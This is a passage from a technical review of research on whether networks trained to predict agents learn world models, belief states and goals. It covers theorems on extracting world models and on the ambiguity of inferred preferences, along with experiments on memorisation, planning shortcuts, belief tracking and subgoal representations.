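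The guarantee does not hold for short-sighted agents. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is perfect at every goal about the next state puts no limits on any transition probability. This agent has to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely the action is to succeed. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so any behaviour is compatible with any value of P between 0 and 1.

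Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 200, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. But these agents planned their actions using an explicit learnt model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to be there, while the claim about agents built without one depends on the proof.

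Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question how many agents could meet the original standard. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every depth. Such an agent can still be reliable on goals that depend on one particular transition, and its behaviour then reveals the probability of only that transition. For example, a robot could model its doors accurately but be wrong about a lift it never needs.

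The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows, under strong assumptions, that a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way. Writers often cite it for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves much less than that, since even a controller that did the same thing in every state would meet the theorem's condition.

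### From the agent to its predictor

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for agents, and extending it to predictors is an inference. Suppose a predictor is given the robot's goal and history, and always assigns more than half its probability to the action the robot will take. If we put the questions about the door to the predictor instead of the robot, we would find the same switching point. The predictor must therefore contain at least as much information about the door as the robot's choices reveal.

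The inference is weaker for predictors that learn from ordinary data. The inference requires accurate predictions for these particular goals, and records of everyday behaviour contain few choices between "at most 30 successes" and "more than 30". A predictor could get all of these choices wrong and still have a low average loss. The inference also requires the predictor to have the goal as an input. If the predictor has to infer the goal, its prediction is an average over several goals, and the switching point may blur or disappear.

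Even where the inference holds, the information is about how the door responds to the robot's actions. A world model describes how the environment responds to actions, so a predictor could have an excellent one without representing how the robot chooses between buttons. If the agent is short-sighted, the predictor may not need the world model either.

### Goals that behaviour leaves open

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as the missing third case, which recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. A predictor watching an unfamiliar agent often has less information than any of these methods use, because it knows neither the agent's goal nor how well the agent reasons.

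Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, three different accounts predict that Sally will hide her marble in the drawer: she wants to keep it and chooses well, she wants Anne to find it but always picks the worst option for that purpose, or she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine that ends at the drawer.

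Choosing the simplest account does not reliably identify what Sally wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the account in which Sally wants the opposite is about as simple as the sensible one. Accounts with an empty reward function, or one that rewards whatever Sally does, are among the simplest. These results are only partly formal because they depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means.

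Watching the agent for longer doesn't reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows the agent's behaviour completely and can predict every action, so perfect prediction does not require knowing the true goal. In the corridor, an agent that wants to reach the right end and steps towards it 90 percent of the time behaves exactly like one that wants to reach the left end and steps away from it 90 percent of the time, so the same counter predicts both.

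Good predictors may still contain goals. In the account where Sally wants nothing, the planner has to produce all her behaviour by itself, and the shortest program that does so might well include a search for good hiding places. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually describes a task much more compactly than a policy does. But their proof undermines any attempt to infer, from accurate predictions alone, which goal a predictor has attributed to the agent.

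### Identical behaviour, different choices

An observer who has matched an agent's behaviour exactly may still predict it wrongly when circumstances change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts on a world model, knows the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it, and chooses whatever it expects to work best.

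Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The outcome depends on blood pressure and on other factors that nobody records. They describe two world models that the AI might have. Both imply the same pattern of blood pressures and outcomes under each treatment, with success in 40 percent of patients on A and 60 percent on B. With either model, the AI prescribes B.

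Now suppose patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. Under the first world model, B will succeed in 80 percent of these patients and A in 20 percent. Under the second, B will succeed in 40 percent and A in 80 percent. The AI will prescribe B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, and an observer could not have used its earlier behaviour to predict which drug it would prescribe.

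The agent's earlier behaviour sometimes lets an observer rule out a decision in advance, and Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when it does. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common, for instance if most patients had that blood pressure anyway. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But an observer who knows only that something about a variable will change, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

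Two predictors of the medical AI could therefore have the same training loss on the old patients but make opposite predictions about what the AI would do with the new ones. This could happen even if one of them ran the AI's own procedure on the AI's own world model and so predicted the new cases correctly.

### Information and algorithms

These theorems constrain only the information a predictor holds. A transformer with the whole history in its context already has the necessary information, because the full text distinguishes all the histories that causal states distinguish. It still has to turn that text into the right probabilities, but the theorems don't restrict how. In the maze, it could work backwards from each goal, search forwards as the agent does, or look up the answer for a maze it has seen before. If all three methods gave the same probabilities, they would also pass the same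 test for a world model.

The theorems also don't determine how a network stores the information. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer built by hand to solve one of their prediction problems perfectly. It does not represent the belief states linearly, although the transformers they trained on the same problem do. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem proves that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

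Looking up answers takes memory for every maze, while searching takes computation at every step. Which method a network learns therefore depends on how much memory and computation it has, and on how many different mazes it has to make predictions for.

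## How data variety, memory and computation decide between memorising and modelling

The ideal predictor averages over every kind of agent that might have produced the history. A trained network can only approximate that average, because it has a fixed number of parameters and layers, and training has to find the computation through many small changes to the parameters.

### When a table runs out of room

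If the maze that the agent walks through to one of two goals is a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell is either open or walled, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 10³⁰. Even if a model could store all the routes for one layout in each of a trillion parameters, it would cover only one layout in 10¹⁸. A search that numbers cells by their distance from a goal is a short procedure that works for every layout, and it visits at most 100 cells.

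If the training data contain only fifty mazes, a table needs at most 50 × 2 × 100 = 10,000 entries, one for each combination of maze, goal and position. It predicts the agent's steps in those mazes as well as the search does, with less computation per step. It has no entry for a fifty-first maze, but that doesn't raise the training loss.

There are too many layouts for a full table, but the model could still use heuristics. A rule such as "head for the goal, and follow the wall when blocked" takes almost no memory and often gives the right step in a new maze. Whether training replaces it with a search depends on how often the rule fails and how much those failures add to the loss.

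### Thousands of tasks

Experimenters can find the point at which a network stops memorising by controlling how many different things there are to memorise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each training sequence contained sixteen examples, each a list of eight random numbers followed by a target. The target was the sum of the eight numbers, each multiplied by its own hidden coefficient, plus some noise. The coefficients stayed the same within a sequence, and the network had to predict each target from its input and the earlier examples. The researchers call a set of coefficients a task. They drew the training tasks from a fixed pool and varied its size.

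If every task comes from the pool, the ideal predictor is the weighted average from the previous section, with the pool's tasks as the possible kinds. It checks the earlier examples against every stored task and weights each task in proportion to e^(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of the task's squared errors so far and σ² is the noise variance. The noise variance in these experiments is 0.25, so a task whose squared errors add up to one more than another's gets about a seventh of its weight. If the coefficients can take any values, the ideal predictor is ridge regression, which needs no stored tasks because it calculates the best-fitting coefficients directly from the examples, with a penalty for large ones.

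With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the networks behaved like the memorising average and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, they behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more sequences for each task. In the larger pools of up to about 16,000 tasks, this brought the networks closer to the memorising average, as expected, because that average has the lowest possible training loss. With about 33,000 tasks or more, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss. The networks also did better on new tasks than a version of the memorising average that blurs each stored task by the best possible amount, so blurred memories don't explain the result.

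The threshold depended on the network and the task. A smaller network switched somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold further. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

### Loss against complexity

Training might settle on a predictor with a higher loss because that predictor is simpler. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formula and tests it in three settings. The first is the regression task. In the second, each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one urn, and the network predicts the next colour. A memorising predictor compares the draws with every urn in the training data, while a generalising predictor only counts the colours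 drawn. With eight possible colours and four red balls in ten draws, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8) = 0.28, where the added numbers allow for colours that have not come up yet. In the third, the network sees a series of labelled items and then one of them again, slightly altered and without its label. It can recall the label from training, or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label.

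Let N be the number of training steps and D the number of tasks. The formula treats the network's prediction as a mixture, σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G, where M and G are the predictions of the memorising and generalising predictors, and σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). If η is 0, the mixture is even, and if η is 3, M gets 95 percent of the weight. The value of η is

η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

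Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, where a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. K_M grows with D because a memorising program has to list the tasks. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

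Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the memorising predictor's advantage in loss accumulates, and the network may switch to memorising and get worse at new tasks. The switch comes when η reaches zero, after a number of steps proportional to (complexity term / ΔL)^(1/(1 − α)). If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time. Adding tasks increases the complexity term and can also shrink ΔL, so with enough tasks the switch may come too late to observe. In the urn experiments, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

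This changes how to interpret the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that networks above it keep getting closer to ridge regression with more data, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. They also found that networks with wider layers memorised more, which the formula represents with a lower β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. A larger predictor may therefore be more likely to memorise answers than a smaller one given the same data.

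The formula, with three constants fitted across 11 training runs, also predicted the networks' outputs under conditions outside the fit. Over a wider set of experiments, it averaged an R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for the labelled items and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. But these figures describe only outputs, so they don't show that a network contains two separate predictors and blends them. The formula also includes only two candidates, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that program length is a crude measure of how hard a procedure is for a transformer to implement.

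Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied regression on inputs of ten numbers, using a network with a single simplified attention layer whose whole course of training they could calculate exactly. When the network trained on ten sequences, each with its own task, it fitted them almost perfectly while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, its error on new tasks fell throughout training. In a version with 100 trainable parameters, ten sequences constrain only ten directions in the space of parameters and leave the other ninety free, which helps to explain the difference. But each added sequence brings a new task, so this setup can't separate the effect of variety from that of more data.

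### What carries over to agents

None of these tasks contains an agent, since urns and lists of coefficients have no beliefs or goals. The generalising predictor doesn't simulate the source of the data either. The source uses known coefficients to produce targets, whereas ridge regression works backwards from the targets to the coefficients. The effect of variety still carries over to predicting agents, because more varied data increases the memory needed to store individual cases relative to that needed for a general procedure.

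What a network can memorise when predicting agents depends on what varies in its training data. If it predicts fifty walkers in mazes that never repeat, it could memorise each walker's habits but would have to work out the routes. If thousands of walkers share one maze, it could memorise the routes but would have to infer each new walker's goal.

### How many steps fit into one prediction

A procedure that is worth learning must also fit into the network. Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another before the network predicts a token. A longer text lets the network do more work in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit.

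Working in parallel can sometimes shorten a chain of steps. Suppose each node on a path has a link to the node before it, and a network has to find the node 64 steps back. Following the links one at a time takes 64 steps. But the network could instead update all the links at once, replacing each node's link with the link of the node it points to. Every link would then reach two steps back. Repeating this extends the links to four steps, then eight, and reaches 64 in six rounds. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, cites a proof that the number of layers needed to trace a path grows only with the logarithm of its length. A network that used this method could reach the same node as an agent that follows the links one by one, without simulating that agent in the strict sense.

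Where a chain of reasoning is too long and has no such parallel version, the network has to use learnt shortcuts, such as recognising a familiar type of position, or write its reasoning out. Each token a language model writes goes back through all the layers, so writing allows more steps. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites proofs that transformers can express more when they write out a chain of thought. However, writing doesn't help a network while it trains on existing text, because if the author left the reasoning out, the network has to predict the conclusion without it.

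Recent models can do a fair amount without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Redwood Research, 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, more than 30,000 questions on subjects including mathematics, coding, theory of mind and strategic reasoning. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the current figure is probably higher. But three minutes of human work doesn't correspond to any particular number of steps in a network, because a model may recall at once what a person has to work out.

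### A plan that training fails to find

A network can have varied data, enough parameters and enough layers, and still not learn the right procedure. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a start node. The input lists the graph's links in random order and names the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The network has to write the path from the start to the goal. The node labels change from example to example, so memorising graphs doesn't help. But the network could solve the task easily by following the links back from the goal to the start and reversing that path.

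The only hard part is choosing the arm. During training, the network predicts each node of the path from the correct earlier ones, which is called teacher forcing. Once it has the first node of the arm, it can find each later node by looking up a single link from the node before. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

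The network quickly learns the cheat, and after that only the first node provides a useful training signal. To get that node right, the network needs a whole chain of correct look-ups. A chain with one wrong step does no better than guessing, so training can't build on partial success. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the network has to find the one correct combination out of 100,000.

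Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples. On new graphs with d arms, the networks chose the right arm about one time in d. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Yet when the researchers trained networks to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learnt the task. The networks therefore had enough capacity, and with two arms the right procedure would have lowered log loss by one bit per path, but the original training didn't find it.

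Predicting an agent in a maze could lead to a similar problem. Once the agent is in a passage, the rule "keep going" predicts most of its steps, and only its choices at forks reveal its plan.

### Ways around the shortcut

One remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on star-shaped graphs with two arms of five nodes. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50 percent regardless of the amount of data. When the network also had to predict one extra token, accuracy reached 100 percent with half a million examples.

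They explain this mathematically for a smaller star, with only one node between the start and the goal. There the extra token is the goal, which is already in the input, so the first layer gets a separate training signal to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that links to it. The trained network still outputs one token at a time, but it works backwards internally to choose the first.

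Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, instead trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Trained on the original 200,000 examples, these networks solved close to 100 percent of the star graphs with up to seven arms. Training networks to predict several tokens ahead failed on some of the same graphs.

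Teoh and colleagues also point out that the next-token loss alone does not guarantee belief states. In another experiment, they trained transformers on random routes through Manhattan. With ordinary training, the network's top prediction was always a legal turn, but when two routes reached the same junction on the way to the same destination, it continued them identically only 65 percent of the time. Training it to predict its own internal state raised this to 71 percent.

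Ordinary next-token training can also succeed when the graph never changes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise the links of a single star-shaped graph with up to 50,000 nodes. They also trained the networks to name the first node on the path to three-quarters of the possible goals. For the remaining goals, the networks named the right first node with up to 100 percent accuracy, on paths of six to ten steps. The networks represented the first and last nodes of an arm by similar vectors, so they could match a goal to its first node without tracing the links between them. The same pattern appeared when the networks trained only on single links. Memorising links can therefore produce something closer to a map of the whole graph than to a table of its links, though the researchers can't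 fully explain why.

Frydenlund showed that next-token training can work even when the graph changes every time, with slight changes to the training examples. Hiding some of the earlier tokens helps, and so does mixing graphs of different sizes or sometimes naming a node partway along the arm as the target. Some of these changes leave the cheat available. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they provide shorter versions of the same problem that the network can learn first. The changes became less reliable as the graphs grew, and no star had more than five arms of fifteen nodes.

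Mazes with forks all along the route provide shorter problems without such changes, because an agent near its goal has fewer choices left than it had at the entrance. Huang and colleagues tested something similar with trees that branch at every node before the last, where the cheat doesn't work. Networks given ordinary next-token training began to learn this task, and performance improved with more data and larger networks.

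## Experiments with predictors trained on artificial agents

It is hard to check whether a predictor of human text keeps track of what the author believed or wanted at each word, because nobody can look this up. Researchers who build an artificial agent know its memory, goals and beliefs at every step, and can often calculate the best possible prediction of what it will do next. They can train a network on the agent's behaviour alone, then look inside the network for information about the agent's memory, goals and beliefs that was left out of the training data.

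Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced an early example, ToMnet, in 2018. Until then, researchers had mostly used inverse planning, in which they wrote down how beliefs and desires lead to actions, then used Bayes' rule to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its actions. ToMnet instead learns from examples of behaviour, summarises each agent in a vector, and can predict agents that were not in its training data. That suggests it infers lasting traits, the second of the four levels of modelling. But *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing makes the parts of the vector correspond to beliefs or desires.

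Like the regression networks trained on small pools of tasks, ToMnet does badly on new cases when its training data vary little. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) tested ToMnet on agents that ran known programs. One agent sorted ten numbers with bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and the predictor had to name the next swap. Other agents searched for the best plan in a small grid. During training, the sorting agent always started from the same list, and the grids hardly changed. On new lists and layouts, ToMnet did much worse than a predictor that could interfere during training, for example by opening a gap in a wall to see whether the agent would change its route.

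### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a much simpler process, which has three hidden states, A, B and C, and produces a string of the same three letters. The process has no beliefs or goals, but its hidden state changes over time, as an agent's beliefs do. After any string, the update rule for belief states gives the exact probability that an ideal predictor would assign to each hidden state.

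In one version of this process, the state stays the same 90 percent of the time and moves to each of the others 5 percent of the time. The process then produces the letter of its new state 85 percent of the time and each other letter 7.5 percent of the time. A predictor that starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the probability of state A rises to 85 percent. If the second letter is also A, it rises to 97 percent. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities become 59 percent for state B, 36 percent for A and 5 percent for C.

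Any three such probabilities define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because each update acts on the results of earlier ones. Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in the final residual stream, which had 64 entries. They found a plane in the stream where the network's activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they used a fifth of the data to find the plane and the rest to test it. When they shuffled the points among the strings, the same method placed every string near the centre of the triangle, so the method alone does not create the pattern.

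A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Its ideal predictor has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. No single layer contained all this information, so the researchers had to combine the layers to recover it.

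The network therefore does the tracking that the third level of modelling requires, although it does not track an agent's beliefs or goals. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs, so their experiments show only that the representations exist. Later experiments found similar representations in recurrent networks, and also found that a transformer stores a separate belief about each of several independent processes running side by side. People in a conversation are not independent, because each responds to what the other says.

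### Agents that read each other's messages

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors of agents that do respond to each other. Each agent is an automaton with a small memory. When it receives a message, it sends a reply and updates its memory, with fixed probabilities that depend on the message and its current memory. Suppose two such agents, T and U, take turns replying to each other. The predictor sees all the messages but neither memory.

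If T has three possible memory states, U has two, and the two memories are independent at the start, the predictor does not need a separate probability for each of the six combinations. The agents affect each other only through messages, and the predictor reads them all. Once it knows the messages, learning U's state would give it no further information about T's. The probability of a combination is therefore the probability of T's state multiplied by the probability of U's state. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that this remains true after every update.

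There is one complication. The predictor receives the messages in pairs, one from each agent. After each pair, U has already chosen its next message, but the predictor has not seen it yet. Its belief about U must therefore cover both U's memory and this pending message. If T has R memory states, U has S, and U can send X different messages, the number of dimensions the predictor needs is

joint: R · S · X − 1

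factored: (R − 1) + (S · X − 1).

Each dimension is a number that the predictor must store, and the subtractions are there because probabilities add up to one. With R = 3, S = 2 and X = 2, a joint belief needs 11 numbers, while separate beliefs about T and U need 2 + 3 = 5. The difference grows quickly with more agents. Ehrlich and colleagues also arranged agents in a ring, each passing messages to the next as in the game of telephone. With three memory states and three messages per agent, a joint belief about N agents needs 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 8N. For five agents, those totals are 59,048 and 40.

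Ehrlich and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the messages. For a pair of agents with R = 3, S = 2 and X = 2, linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs about both agents from the final residual stream, with an R² of at least 0.992 on new sequences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with the two agents' roles swapped, the probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the network had any training. The sequences were only eight tokens long, so the latest token probably determines much of the belief, and even an untrained network carries information about that token to the final residual stream.

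Changing the beliefs gave stronger evidence that the network uses a separate belief about each agent. The researchers replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, by editing the part of the residual stream that represents that agent. If the beliefs are separate, the network should then predict what an ideal predictor would, given the new belief about one agent and the old belief about the other. The swap closed about 98 percent of the gap between the network's original prediction and this target. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions also gave close to ideal predictions for each mixture, which suggests that the network learnt a general relation between beliefs and predictions rather than a list of cases.

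The swaps worked only after the researchers chose the right directions in the residual stream. Editing along the directions that the probes used sometimes had little effect on the output, even though those directions matched the beliefs, much as Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe. The researchers instead worked out how the whole stream changes when a belief changes, and edited it to match. They made these edits after the last layer, where the network only turns the stream into probabilities. The swaps therefore show that the output depends on the beliefs, but they don't show how the earlier layers update those beliefs.

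Swaps closed more than 96 percent of the gap except when they involved an automaton with two memory states that sends a 1 only when it resets, or that automaton's partner. Three of these four swaps closed between 69 and 90 percent of the gap. The fourth moved the prediction further from the target than leaving the network alone would have done. An edit designed not to disturb the other agent's part of the stream turned this into an improvement of 14 percent. The researchers do not know why these cases fail.

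In the telephone game, the networks also used about as many dimensions as separate beliefs require. For three or more agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the stream was within one of the number for separate ideal beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many. Lack of space does not explain this, at least for three agents, since joint beliefs would have needed only 19 of the stream's 120 dimensions.

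These networks track several agents' changing memories at once, which is the bookkeeping of the third level. But the agents, like the authors in Andreas's toy experiment, don't deliberate, so the experiment can't test for the fourth level.

### Hearing half of a conversation

Keeping a separate belief about each agent is enough only if the predictor sees every message. Suppose you hear someone near you giving directions to the station over the phone, but you can't hear the caller. The caller probably asked the way, and so is probably lost. Your belief about the caller now depends on what you think the person near you was responding to, so you can no longer reason about the two people separately.

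Ehrlich and colleagues tested this by hiding one agent's messages, which they call a form of coarse-graining. They used agents with five memory states and three messages. When the predictor saw both sides, eight dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the ideal beliefs. When it saw only one side, it had to keep track of more, and the number rose to about 22. In the trained networks, the average rose from 16 dimensions to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. At a threshold of 80 percent of the variation, however, there was no consistent difference.

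Stories and conversations also leave out much of what happens between people, such as glances, tone of voice and events off the page. A language model could therefore track every character in a story well without a separate compartment for each.

### Agent-shaped parts without agents

Separate compartments would not prove that the data came from agents either. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two automata exchanging messages can produce any pair of data streams, whatever the real source. If xₜ and yₜ are the items in the two streams at time t, the rules of probability always allow the split

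P(xₜ, yₜ | past) = P(yₜ | past) · P(xₜ | yₜ, past).

An automaton that remembers the past and sends yₜ can supply the first factor, and one that reads yₜ and replies with xₜ can supply the second. This description fits a town's daily rainfall and temperature as well as it fits a conversation between two people. One imaginary agent reads the temperatures and outputs rainfall, and the other reads the rainfall and outputs a temperature, but neither has desires or beliefs. So if a researcher found two parts inside a network that each update in response to the other's output, this alone would not show that agents produced the training data.

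The imaginary agents need more memory for some sources than for others. For some data, one of them would have to remember the entire history, and splitting the belief in two would save little. A compact split is therefore evidence that the data divide in that way, but it is not evidence of agency, since weather data might divide just as neatly. The same data can also have several splits, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer will learn.

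To show that part of a network represents an agent, researchers need evidence of something more specific to agents, such as a goal that leads to different actions in different circumstances.

### Goals that nobody labelled

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on agents that did pursue goals. In one environment, an agent moved around a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls, whose positions changed every episode. It had to step on certain colours in a set order. Each task consisted of three subgoals, and each subgoal was one of the same four pairs of colours. A program calculated the agent's shortest route. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot walked to coloured areas by controlling eight joints.

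The predictors saw what the agents observed and did, but not their goals. For each step, the loss was

−ln P(action) − λ · ln P(next observation),

where λ sets how much the network also has to predict what the agent will see next. The grid predictor was a six-layer transformer. Linear probes identified the agent's current subgoal about 30 percent of the time in its early layers, and about 50 percent from roughly the middle layer onwards. Guessing among four subgoals would be right about 25 percent of the time. Even an ideal predictor would make mistakes, because an agent that has just started on a new subgoal may not have revealed it yet. As the agent's actions provided more evidence, the probes gave more probability to the correct subgoal.

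The researchers then tested whether they could use these representations to direct the network. They added a small linear controller at one layer, which changes the residual stream e according to

e ← e + U_g · e,

where U_g is a matrix for subgoal g. They trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true labels, without changing the predictor itself. They then let the predictor choose actions in the grid and switched on the controllers in a new order. With the controllers, it achieved a high success rate on a task of six subgoals, twice as many as in any training task. Without them, actions sampled from the predictor would complete such tasks only about once in a million attempts. (Whether a predictor with a goal that outsiders can switch on counts as a mesa-optimizer is a question for a later section.)

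The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoal from later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers translate the subgoal into individual actions. If so, changing the subgoal near the end of the network leaves too few layers to translate the new one.

How well the controllers worked also depended on how the researchers had trained the predictor. Longer training generally helped, even though probes near the output became less accurate after about 100,000 steps. Giving some weight to predicting observations also helped. When this weight was very low, some networks developed no usable subgoals, but the researchers suspect that this is specific to their environment. If it held more widely, it would suggest that predicting an agent's surroundings helps a network learn the agent's goals. Adding random mistakes to the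 agents' behaviour made little difference.

Because the researchers trained the controllers with labels, the controllers may have supplied some of the goal-directed behaviour rather than only activating what the predictor had already learnt. A further experiment without labels partly addresses this. The researchers trained a second network to generate controllers that would improve the predictor's accuracy, and let it read whole recordings, including what happened later. It learnt to change controllers almost exactly when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. When they trained both networks together instead, this pattern disappeared, and the second network usually changed controllers only once, at the start. Learning to predict actions had apparently already organised the predictor around subgoals.

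The controllers from this experiment had a weaker effect on behaviour. Switching on a "go to blue" controller partway through a walk raised the robot's rate of reaching blue from 23 to 36 percent. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. These controllers came from noisy samples taken in other layouts, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

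The predictors clearly reach the third level, since they follow a goal that changes during the episode, but it is less clear whether they reach the fourth. A steered predictor can get around walls in new layouts, so it must work out its steps. But with only four walls in 49 squares, heading for the right colour and stepping around anything in the way would usually be enough. The probes tested for subgoals, not for routes that the network evaluates and rejects. In the robot's case, the original agent did no search for a predictor to reproduce, because a path-finding program gave it directions.

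### False beliefs that barely affect the score

These agents acted on the true layout, so the experiments can't separate an agent's beliefs from the facts. Doering and colleagues built simulated pedestrians with false beliefs to study that difference. The pedestrians could walk to 24 places, such as classrooms, cafés and gyms, in six categories. All the places were open, but some pedestrians believed that up to five were closed. For each walk, a pedestrian chose a category based on lasting preferences, picked a place in it that they believed was open, and took a fairly short route there.

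The researchers trained several networks to predict the destination. One saw only the route so far. Another also saw 15 of the pedestrian's other walks, five of them recent. Two more saw the same walks and trained on labels of the pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs. In one of these two, the part that predicted the destination could use only the route and the network's own estimates of the preferences and beliefs, a restriction the researchers call a bottleneck. They also tested a Bayesian method with a built-in rule for how pedestrians choose routes. The table shows how often each method predicted the right destination halfway through a walk, for false beliefs that had appeared in training and for new combinations of them.

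| Method | Familiar beliefs | New beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| Route and other walks | 31.5% | 26.3% |
| Route and other walks, with labels | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| Route and other walks, with labels and bottleneck | 36.3% | 34.4% |
| Bayesian method | 34.8% | 34.0% |

For the network without labels, seeing a pedestrian's other walks raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the false beliefs were familiar, but by only 0.5 points when they were new. This suggests that the network learnt which habits went with particular beliefs, rather than a general way to infer what a pedestrian believes. But each test had only 480 walks, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The researchers also did not probe this network for beliefs, so it may encode more about them than it uses.

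Learning about beliefs could do little to improve the network's predictions. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief estimate from the network with the bottleneck, its accuracy changed by less than one point, whereas removing the preference estimate made it much less accurate. A false belief changes the destination only if the pedestrian would otherwise have gone to one of the few places they think are closed. There is also little evidence about beliefs, since five recent walks can reach at most five of the 24 places. A pedestrian may not have visited a particular café lately even if they know it is open.

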